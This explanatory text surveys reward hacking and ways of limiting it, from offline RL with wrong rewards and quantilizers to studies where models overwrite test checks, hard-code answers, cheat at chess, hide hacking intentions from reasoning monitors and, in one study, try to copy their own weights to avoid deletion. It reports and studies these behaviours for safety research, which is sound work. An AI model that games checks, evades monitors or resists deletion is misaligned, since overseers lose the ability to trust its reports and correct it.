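The choice of data can specify a task almost by itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic about actions the data don't cover. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and Decision Transformer predicts which actions would fit a requested total reward.

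One set of tests used 15 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark in which simulated robots should move forward as fast as possible. An episode ends if the hopper or the walker falls, while the half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. The table gives some of ATAC's results, on a scale where about 100 is expert performance. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions without using rewards.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
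|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. With every reward set to zero, its hopper stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, while the average in the data was 457. Other algorithms were less robust. On the medium walker data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards.

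#### Why it can work

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. Touching a key earns 1 and touching lava earns −1. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. They trained an agent with PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that starts with low value estimates and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of any action that appears n times in a given state. When a record ends early, no data follows, and PEVI gives a future without data the worst possible value. The longest records are those that reach the key, so the agent learned to go there under all three wrong rewards, while plain imitation failed.

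They call this tendency to remain within the data a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the recorded reward, subject to the constraint that the policy stays within the data's support. The proof considers every reward function that matches the recorded rewards on the data and takes values between −R and 1 elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions. One of them gives a large penalty to everything outside the data, so the learned policy must rarely go there. Plain reweighting does not account for the differences between these functions.

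Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues express this as a *positive data bias*, defined for a set of rewards that may be wrong. The definition covers every policy that, under some reward in the set, has an expected reward within δ of the best available inside the data and a discounted number of steps outside the data of at most δ. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if the true value of every such policy falls short of the best possible by at most ε plus a term proportional to δ. Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally.

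Their main theorem requires the following:

1. All the rewards in the set lie between −1 and 1.
2. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for that set.
3. At least one policy can stay within the data indefinitely.
4. Allowing a small departure from the data raises the best achievable recorded reward only slightly, and this gain vanishes as the allowed departure goes to zero. The best policy within the data must also have a finite coverage coefficient.
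5. The algorithm is pessimistic enough, which means that R is large compared with the gain in condition 4 divided by the allowed departure.

With high probability, the learned policy's true value is then within about ε of the best, and the policy rarely leaves the data. This result depends mostly on the second condition, which requires nearly every policy the algorithm might choose to be good already. A developer can't verify that condition without knowing something about the true reward.

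#### Where it fails

Wider coverage improves the best policy that an algorithm could learn from the right reward, but it also makes the result depend more on the reward, so a wrong one can do more harm. Several different policies produced the medium-replay data for the hopper, so many policies stay within the data, some much better than others. ATAC needed the true reward to find the good ones, and its score fell from 101.5 to 48.1 when the reward was negated. The half-cheetah can't end an episode early by falling, so survival doesn't indicate how good a policy is, and all three wrong rewards gave worse results than imitation.

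The agents also got some information about the true objective in other ways. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues chose the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, using true performance in trial runs. In the data with wrong rewards, they also removed the steps in which the hopper or walker fell. Falling was then outside the data, so a pessimistic algorithm would learn to avoid it. This deletion clearly specified an objective by omission, but it alone doesn't explain the high scores, since ATAC scored 88.1 on the medium hopper data with the true reward and the same steps removed.

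The researchers made a similar choice in 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, where they marked success as a state the agent could remain in forever. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC then succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for imitation. Li and colleagues note that without this marker the data would not generally have a positive bias.

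In a safety test, ATAC and PSPI were trained on a dataset from which every step with a safety cost had been deleted. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of 16 tasks, including one where its rounded cost equaled the limit, and PSPI did so on six. The best purpose-built method for each task stayed within the limit on seven. On two tasks, both ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit more than fivefold, so deleting unsafe steps did not reliably produce a safe policy.

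Data bias can also make the learned behavior worse. If a robot's operators stop recording as soon as it completes a task, without marking the success, then all the long records are failures, and completing the task takes the robot into situations the data doesn't cover. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would learn to avoid completing the task, even if every recorded step had the correct reward. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset may persist in the same way, and that relabelling the rewards can't easily correct them.

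Plain reweighting has no such protection against wrong rewards. If every reward is zero, the exponential weights are all equal and the method is ordinary imitation. In the coding case at β = 0.1, negating the rewards would make failed attempts more than 99.9% of the target. Pessimism wouldn't help there either if each complete program counts as one action, because the data include every recorded program and nothing comes after it. The experiments involved only simulated robots, so they are weak evidence about language models.

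### Limiting how far selection can go

Another approach is to assume that the reward will be wrong somewhere and limit how much selection it can cause. In *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives an example of what she wanted to avoid. An agent that maximizes its stock market winnings might cause a crash, because its objective doesn't account for crashes.

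A *quantilizer* works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution P over courses of action, such as what a competent person would do.
2. Rank the possible courses of action by their proxy reward.
3. Keep the top fraction q of P, measured by probability.
4. Draw one course of action from that part, with the same relative probabilities as under P.

If several options tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives them the remaining probability in proportion to their base probability.

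The quantilizer's distribution Q is zero below the cut-off and at most P(y)/q above it. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

Σ_y Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ_y P(y) c(y).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base cost. This is the same growth limit that applies to weights, with 1/q as the largest weight relative to the average. The bound applies even if nobody can write down the cost function, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong.

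If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the risk of disaster can rise from one in 1,000 to one in ten. It gets that high only if every disaster is in the top 1% by proxy reward, but this is plausible when the disasters are reward hacks. To guarantee a risk of at most 2%, q would have to be at least 0.05.

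If the earlier policy in the coding case is the base, and the old scorer ranks the programs, the results are:

| q | Correct | Hard-coded | Overwrites | Largest possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89.95% | 10% | 0.05% | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 0.02 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50 times |
| 0.001 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,000 times |

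A moderate q gives mostly correct programs, while a very small q selects the hack as surely as maximizing the reward would.

A developer can apply the method to a fixed dataset by filtering it to the top fraction q of the records. Otherwise, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. An approximate version draws 1,000 answers from a model, ranks them and, for q = 0.01, picks one of the best ten at random. Always taking the best of 100 answers has the same bound, because an unwanted behaviour can be chosen only if at least one of the 100 answers contains it.

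The bound applies when an agent chooses a complete course of action at once. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, growth compounds as it does with token weights. Even at q = 0.5, a particular sequence of ten steps can become up to 1,024 times as common.

Choosing q requires an estimate of the base cost, which is the method's weakest point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The choice can be fairly safe without checking every apple, but someone needs to know roughly how many are rotten. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate that error or set an acceptable risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents whose observed reward may be wrong, sets the threshold by hand and lists adapting it automatically as an open question.

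Data from the base distribution may not be enough to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If 1,000 records contain no disasters, the disaster rate could still be 0.3%, which allows a risk of 30% at q = 0.01. An event that happens once in a million cases and costs 1,000 units adds 0.001 to the expected cost, but 1,000 records would almost certainly not include it.

### When the base only imitates a trusted policy

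The base is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it can be less safe than the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects KL penalties and limits.

Suppose trusted programmers never overwrite the test file, while a model that imitates them does so once in 1,000 programs. KL(programmers ‖ model) is only about 0.001, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure of likelihood training. A new policy that always overwrites has a divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the model, so a KL limit of 10 from the model would allow it, even though its divergence from the programmers is infinite. Likelihood training keeps the model from ruling out what people do, but it doesn't stop the model from giving some probability to things they would never do.

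The same gap affects quantilizers. If the base cost of 0.001 in the earlier example comes entirely from imitation errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause disasters 10% of the time, even though the people it was meant to resemble would never cause one.

Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation would not solve the problem. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The argument has four steps:

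1. Take any hypothesis that fits the recorded behaviour. A second hypothesis says that people will act the same way until some new kind of event happens, and will then do whatever earns nearly the highest reward.
2. The event has never happened, so the records fit both hypotheses equally well. The imitator can't rule out the second.
3. If describing the switch takes k extra bits of program, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the first.
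4. Once the event happens, a trained policy can follow the second hypothesis. The KL cost of switching is at most about 0.69k, however long the policy continues afterwards.

For k = 20, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the penalty for the switch is at most about 14. This bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only reduces the set of events that are still new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. As with the two scorers, hypotheses about people can agree on every record and differ elsewhere.

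#### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The same model without this training played the student. The teacher's reward was a second model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers set a strict limit of either 10 or 20 on the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty.

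With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student gave empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because the untrained model also predicts more empty turns once a conversation contains several. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the agents limited to 10 in 84.7% of comparisons, and to those limited to 20 in 88.7%.

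A limit that looks strict per token can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was about as common or more common, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons other than its reward, so the claim that high-reward policies tend to be simple remains untested. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and its training text didn't come from trusted teachers. A divergence of 10 would suggest that one in 22,000 real conversations features such a silent teacher. Cohen and colleagues consider this implausible, but they did not measure it. They did only three runs with the higher limit and four with the lower, one of which they discarded because its agent had learned too little.

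#### Stricter bases and limits

Limiting a different measure of distance would not necessarily work better than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of behaviours. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the base is the trusted policy itself. In the coding case, a limit of 0.05 would let overwriting rise from 0.01% to about 5%.

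A quantilizer with a moderate q is stricter than the KL limits in the experiment. At q = 0.01, its divergence from the base is at most log 100, or about 4.6, and the probability of a course of action can rise from one in a million under the base to at most one in 10,000. These bounds hold only if the agent chooses its whole course of action at once. They also limit how much the agent can improve on the base.

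Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base instead. Their *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. Any probability left over goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true trusted policy is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted policy does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the trusted policy.

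The proposal is still theoretical. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. When the hypotheses disagree strongly, the agent may have to ask for help instead of acting. An earlier theorem implies that such requests become rare over time, but someone must be available to answer them.

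## Looking for reward hacks under each method

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical base or limit that rules out reward hacks, so developers also have to look for them. Where to look depends on how a hack reaches the model:

| Kind of hack | How it reaches the model | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The dataset contains it, and training copies it | The records, starting with those that have the most weight |
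| Generalized | No record contains it, but a model trained on the records produces it | Outputs of the trained model |
| Discovered | The policy samples it during reward optimization, and the scorer rewards it | New samples throughout training |

In the coding case, hard-coded answers are a recorded hack. Overwriting the test file is a generalized hack if training on the 1,000 records alone makes it more common, and a discovered hack if it becomes more common because the scorer rewards new samples of it, as in the round-by-round table.

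### Hacks recorded in the data

Hacks already in the dataset are the easiest to find, because a developer can read it before training starts. A developer who reads 20 random records out of the 1,000 has about a 33% chance of seeing a program with hard-coded answers. Drawing the 20 in proportion to their weights at β = 0.1 raises the chance to about 95%, because these programs carry 14% of the total weight.

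A dataset can contain reward hacks that nobody asked for. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number game into a small programming task. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the code that checks the solution, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward is 1 only if the model's expression solves the original problem, and the researchers used it to measure hacking, not for training.

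They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini as examples for smaller models and kept the 15,599 with a proxy reward of 1. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks. The researchers had built the environment so that a model could cheat, but they had not told o4-mini to. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

Filtering on the proxy reward can't remove such hacks, because each one earned the full proxy reward. Someone reading random records from the filtered file would need to read about 250 for a 95% chance of seeing one. A program can do better by comparing the files before and after, since every hack in this environment changes the problem or the check. Hard-coded answers in the coding case change neither, so someone has to read those programs or run them on new tests.

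### Hacks that no record contains

#### From mild hacks to other misconduct

A developer might remove the harmful hacks from a dataset and leave the mild ones. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, tested what models learn from mild hacks alone. Its dataset has 1,073 short conversations about 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each conversation, the user explains how they will judge the answer, for instance by looking for polite phrases, and the assistant gives a poor answer that does well on that measure. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and a filter based on the same model removed harmful or dishonest ones.

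The researchers fine-tuned four models on these conversations. The models then exploited scoring methods that were not in the data and preferred graders who were less likely to notice poor work. When asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave the maximum score. Playing chess through a computer terminal, the trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games without any prompting. When told to cheat, it succeeded in 8% of games, compared with 27% before training. A control model trained on ordinary short conversations had similar trouble, so the short format probably caused the loss of skill.

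GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scoring. It sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans, gave dangerous advice, or tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights. Training on the full mixture caused this broader misbehavior even when the researchers diluted it heavily with ordinary conversations, but training only on the coding hacks did not.

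Taylor and colleagues chose the recorded hacks themselves, and earlier work had given them reason to test for wider misconduct. A developer without that reason could have read all 1,073 conversations and found nothing about shutdown or ruling humanity. The experiment used simple tasks and supervised training, so it doesn't show whether hacks that spread during reward optimization have the same effect.

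*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that hacking can also spread from minor-harm tasks to serious-harm ones. After supervised fine-tuning on minor-harm tasks, successful hacking on serious-harm tasks rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, which probably makes it easier for hacking to spread between them.

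How far hacking spreads to new kinds of exploit also depends on the model. EleutherAI's report *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the kinds and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A developer should therefore sample the trained model with ordinary prompts, to see how often it hacks by default, and with prompts that ask for a hack, to see whether it can.

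#### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged hacking

A dataset can increase hacking even if every recorded answer is honest. The evidence comes from ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They used coding problems that come with visible test cases, one of which expects a wrong result. A program can pass every test only by treating that case specially, which counts as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

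1. Give GPT-4o-mini the problems along with an instruction to pass the tests, even if that requires special treatment for the incorrect ones. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. Draw ten answers to each problem and keep one at random from those that a language model, acting as a judge, classified as honest. Check the result by hand. This left 146 answers.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on these answers, but remove the instruction from the prompts.
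4. Test the model on new problems of the same type.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers trained on honest answers and left the instruction in the prompts, the model hacked less often than before.

This difference comes from the prompt to which the target applies, not from the weights, which give hacks a target probability of zero in both cases. Let x be a problem and e the instruction to hack. The recorded answers come from π(y | x, e) with the hacks removed. If e stays in the prompt, training moves π(y | x, e) towards a version of itself without hacks. If e is removed, training moves π(y | x) towards answers that the model wrote when given e, which differ from its usual answers in more than the final program.

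The most visible difference is in the reasoning before each program. Half of the recorded reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as incorrect. Some of it discussed special treatment for the incorrect test before ending with an honest solution.

Training on answers that end honestly can still increase hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model considers special treatment in 5% of its answers and goes through with it in 60% of those, so it hacks 3% of the time. If training makes it consider special treatment in 32% of its answers but go through with it in only 20% of those, the hacking rate rises to 6.4%. A model that considered special treatment in 80% of its answers before training, and went through with it in the same 60% of those, would start with a hacking rate of 48%. Training that brought it to the same 32% and 20%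 would lower that rate to 6.4%.

Results from other models fit this pattern. After training on the answers from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

This comparison also tests another explanation, *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text has no visible connection to the trait. Subliminal learning should mostly disappear when the writer and the student are different models. The difference remained, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, but it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

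Readers of the post disputed three points:

- **The reasoning.** The researchers concluded that training on reasoning about hacks had encouraged hacking. Several readers suggested training on the programs alone. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable, but they had not done it, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Of ten randomly chosen answers, they considered the reasoning in only two clearly suspicious and in one borderline.
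- **The labels.** One reader doubted that the data contained no hacks, since the judge could make mistakes. It did miss two or three, which the researchers found by hand and removed. They also published the data and reported the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. With only 146 answers, other people can check the labels themselves.
- **The comparison.** The post reported that honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on nothing but hacks. A reader objected that the hacks still had the instruction in their prompts, so that model was learning to hack when told to. This is a fair criticism. When the researchers removed the instruction from those prompts too, training on hacks produced the most hacking of all. The main result doesn't depend on this comparison, because it compares the trained model with the original.

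The researchers tested only this type of problem and said that the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that the technique reduces several kinds of misbehaviour when the contrast is reversed, so that answers are generated with a prompt that encourages misbehaviour less than the training prompt does. Both results give anyone inspecting a dataset a reason to record the prompt that produced each answer and to read the reasoning as well as the final result.

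#### Documents that only discuss hacking

A model's training text can affect how often it reward hacks without containing examples of hacking. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated two sets of documents about Claude, the company's model family. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never does this. Both discussed the subject in general terms, without demonstrations. The researchers continued pre-training several models on one set or the other, then measured how often the models hacked.

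| Model and behaviour | Neither set | "Claude hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (XL), hacks on varied tasks | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, hacks on varied tasks | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku, attempts to replace a test function | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The models in the last row had also had a short round of reinforcement learning to teach them the answer format. The documents did not have the same effect in every model. Those about hacking did not increase hacking in one of the medium-sized models, and those about honesty did not reduce it in the smallest. Some of the criteria for the varied tasks were vague, such as whether a text used pretentious language, so an ordinary answer could count as a hack.

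More realistic later training eliminated or nearly eliminated attempts to replace the test function, but small differences in subtler behaviour sometimes remained. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful, after which the models reasoned very little about how to maximize reward. They then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them learned to hack more, but those previously trained on the documents about hacking reasoned substantially more about maximizing reward. So even if samples taken before reward optimization look clean, a difference between models may still appear during it.

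Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used a very large amount of text, including about 150 million tokens of documents about hacking. The work also shows how hard generalized hacks can be to detect. Searching the documents for hacks would find none, and an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.02% to 0.09% would require about 17,600 samples from each model.

### Hacks discovered during reward optimization

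#### A planted loophole

The benchmark *Steering RL Training* follows a hack that the model discovers during training, from when it almost never occurs until it dominates. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming puzzles from LeetCode. The scorer ran a function containing the tests, and a deliberate loophole let the model replace this function with its own. The prompt named the function but did not say that the model could replace it.

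Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 new answers, so if every problem were equally likely to produce a hack, there would be a 21% chance of at least one attempt in the first step and a 90% chance in the first ten. Hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. On test problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

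The researchers had planted the loophole, but the variety of ways the model used it surprised them. Some replacement functions checked nothing, some checked only easy cases, and some contained wrong answers that matched the output of the model's own program. Someone looking for only one form of the hack would have missed the others.

The time a developer has to notice a reward hack depends on how the hack grows. Suppose it starts at 0.09% of answers and reaches half at step 90. If its odds grow by the same factor at every step, it passes 1% at about step 31. Under the softmax update that Yao and colleagues worked out, a behaviour grows more slowly while it is rare and faster later. With only two options and a constant difference in reward, the hack would not pass 1% until about step 81, nine steps before it reaches half. Real runs may follow neither curve, but inspecting samples only every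 50 steps could miss nearly all of the rise.

No one can read 256 programs at every step, so developers use automatic monitors. The benchmark tested *penalties*, which lower the reward of any answer the monitor flags, and *screening*, which removes flagged answers from the update. With a monitor that always recognized successful hacks, penalties kept hacking at about zero, but screening let it rise slowly to 0.9%. The monitor did not flag correct programs that also replaced the function, so these kept earning rewards and became more common. As with the honest answers from GPT-4o-mini, training on good results can also reinforce a bad habit that comes with them.

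Less accurate monitors often worked but sometimes failed badly. When a monitor with 90% accuracy was used to apply penalties, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A language model judge classified 67% of answers correctly in a test before training, but only about 50% during training. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. There were too few such runs to establish whether the model had learned to evade the monitors, but the drop is reason enough to keep checking a monitor against hand-labelled samples from the current policy.

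#### Predicting when a hack takes over

If a hack's starting rate predicted when it would take over, a developer could measure that rate once and use it to plan inspections. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested whether it does, using 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models with 33 combinations of settings and two planted loopholes. The paper defines *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

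A higher starting rate did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. Some models that hacked more before training took much longer to reach onset than models that had hacked very little. Onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and it varied even between runs with identical settings. It came earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. Starting with the easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders did, possibly because correct answers are rare on the hard problems that come later, so the hack competes with fewer of them.

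The most common flaw before training isn't always the one that spreads. In one of the loopholes, the scorer gave full marks to any program that passed the few examples in the problem statement. At first, many of the passing programs were genuine but incorrect attempts and far fewer had hard-coded the results, but hard-coding came to dominate during training.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which together form S_t. At each step, it draws a batch of outcomes B_t from these probabilities and updates them. In simplified form,

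S_{t+1} ∝ a(B_t) S_t + b(B_t),

where a strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and b adds new ones. Both terms let a hack on one problem affect the others. The simulator learns a and b from a few real runs and can then simulate settings that nobody has tried.

After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion, with an average error of 11.3% across eight combinations of settings. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an average error of 23.5%. Both errors were zero for one combination, probably because hacking never became dominant within the run. Without that combination, the averages are about 13% and 27%. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems. In real runs, these orders delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four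 standard orders.

The simulator can also help a developer decide which samples to read, because the b term estimates how strongly a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others. For the three problems with the strongest effect, the sampled answers were all hard-coded or used similar shortcuts. But the simulator can only count hacks that a detector recognizes. It would classify an unknown exploit as a correct answer or as "anything else", so a prediction that hacking will start late wouldn't cover it.

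#### When a model doesn't find the hack

A model won't necessarily learn to use a planted loophole. EleutherAI tried to get models to hack through reinforcement learning on its 750 problems, mostly using Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts, and added hints about the exploits to the problem descriptions. Even so, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

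In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, a smaller model from the same family learned to hack in every run. The number of loopholes may explain part of the difference. In the benchmark, the same hack earned a reward on every problem. EleutherAI's problems had 26 kinds of exploit, or about 29 problems for each kind if they were evenly spread, so a model that learned one exploit could use it on only a small part of the data. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another, which fits how rarely the fine-tuned Qwen model used new exploits unasked. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

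EleutherAI's method is useful even when nobody knows which exploit to expect. It scores each answer with two checkers, one with a loophole and one secure, and a growing gap between the scores is a warning sign. But some of the gap in EleutherAI's results came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker checker missed, so someone still has to read the answers on which the scores differ. A hack that passes both checkers produces no gap, so finding it requires reading high-scoring answers too.

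#### Hacks that nobody planted

The researchers in these experiments knew roughly what to look for because they had built the loopholes. Developers of commercial models often lack that knowledge. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of ChatGPT that had learned to please users at the expense of accuracy, which OpenAI had to withdraw after release. This suggests that OpenAI had not foreseen the problem, or at least not how serious it would be. A monitor for coding exploits would not catch an answer that flatters the user, because such an answer doesn't tamper with any file or test.

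They also cite OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned during training on coding tasks to change the test cases instead of fixing the bugs. Khalifa and colleagues add that under stronger optimization, the model began to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while it continued to hack. Both accounts are second-hand and don't establish what OpenAI expected, but they show why reading a model's reasoning can't replace checking what a program does.

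A developer may find a hack but be unable to fix it in time. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report in which Anthropic said that hacks and loopholes were appearing faster than it could filter or repair them.

### Recorded hacks that return during reward optimization

A hack in the fine-tuning data can seem to disappear after supervised fine-tuning and then spread during reward optimization. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on the Countdown task with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the real task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the 15,599 solutions from o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning.

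After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. If they had copied the 1.2% rate in the data, a check of 100 samples would have had a 30% chance of finding no hacks. During reinforcement learning, however, several began to hack within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked on more than 96% of problems. Llama3.1-8B didn't learn to hack, and some smaller models hacked on fewer than 20% of problems, so the hacks in the data did not affect every model equally.

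To separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of dataset size, the researchers trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began latest when the share was 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how quickly hacking rose, and the hacking rate reached about 80% with all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger ones. Giving a recorded hack a low weight may therefore only delay it if the model is then trained to optimize a reward.

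The recorded examples may also influence which hack a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the recorded hacks, nearly always replaced the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute. The researchers attribute this difference to the recorded examples, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

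Hacking also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the share of programs that passed the visible tests by hacking, out of all that passed them, rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but 17% after reinforcement learning. These models hard-coded the visible test results instead of replacing the check, so a monitor that compared files would have missed the hacks. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

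Removing every recorded hack before fine-tuning was the most effective remedy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then almost never hacked throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy tested. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter version lowered the share of honest solutions to zero, which a developer who measured only hacking would have missed.

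Removing the hacks required an exact test of whether each recorded solution was correct, and many tasks have no such test. How the data was generated may also matter. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, whereas ariana_azarbal and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged hacking. They removed the hacks from the answers, but training on the remaining honest answers still made GPT-4o-mini hack more.

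## Choosing between the methods and combining them

A developer who can test exactly whether an answer is right can let a model search for answers that nobody has recorded. A developer without such a test may do better with a file of good examples. Three questions usually settle the choice, and taking them in this order saves work:

1. Do the data contain the wanted behaviour, and often enough?
2. If not, does the reward still measure success on behaviours that nobody has listed?
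3. Can someone inspect new outputs before training reinforces them?

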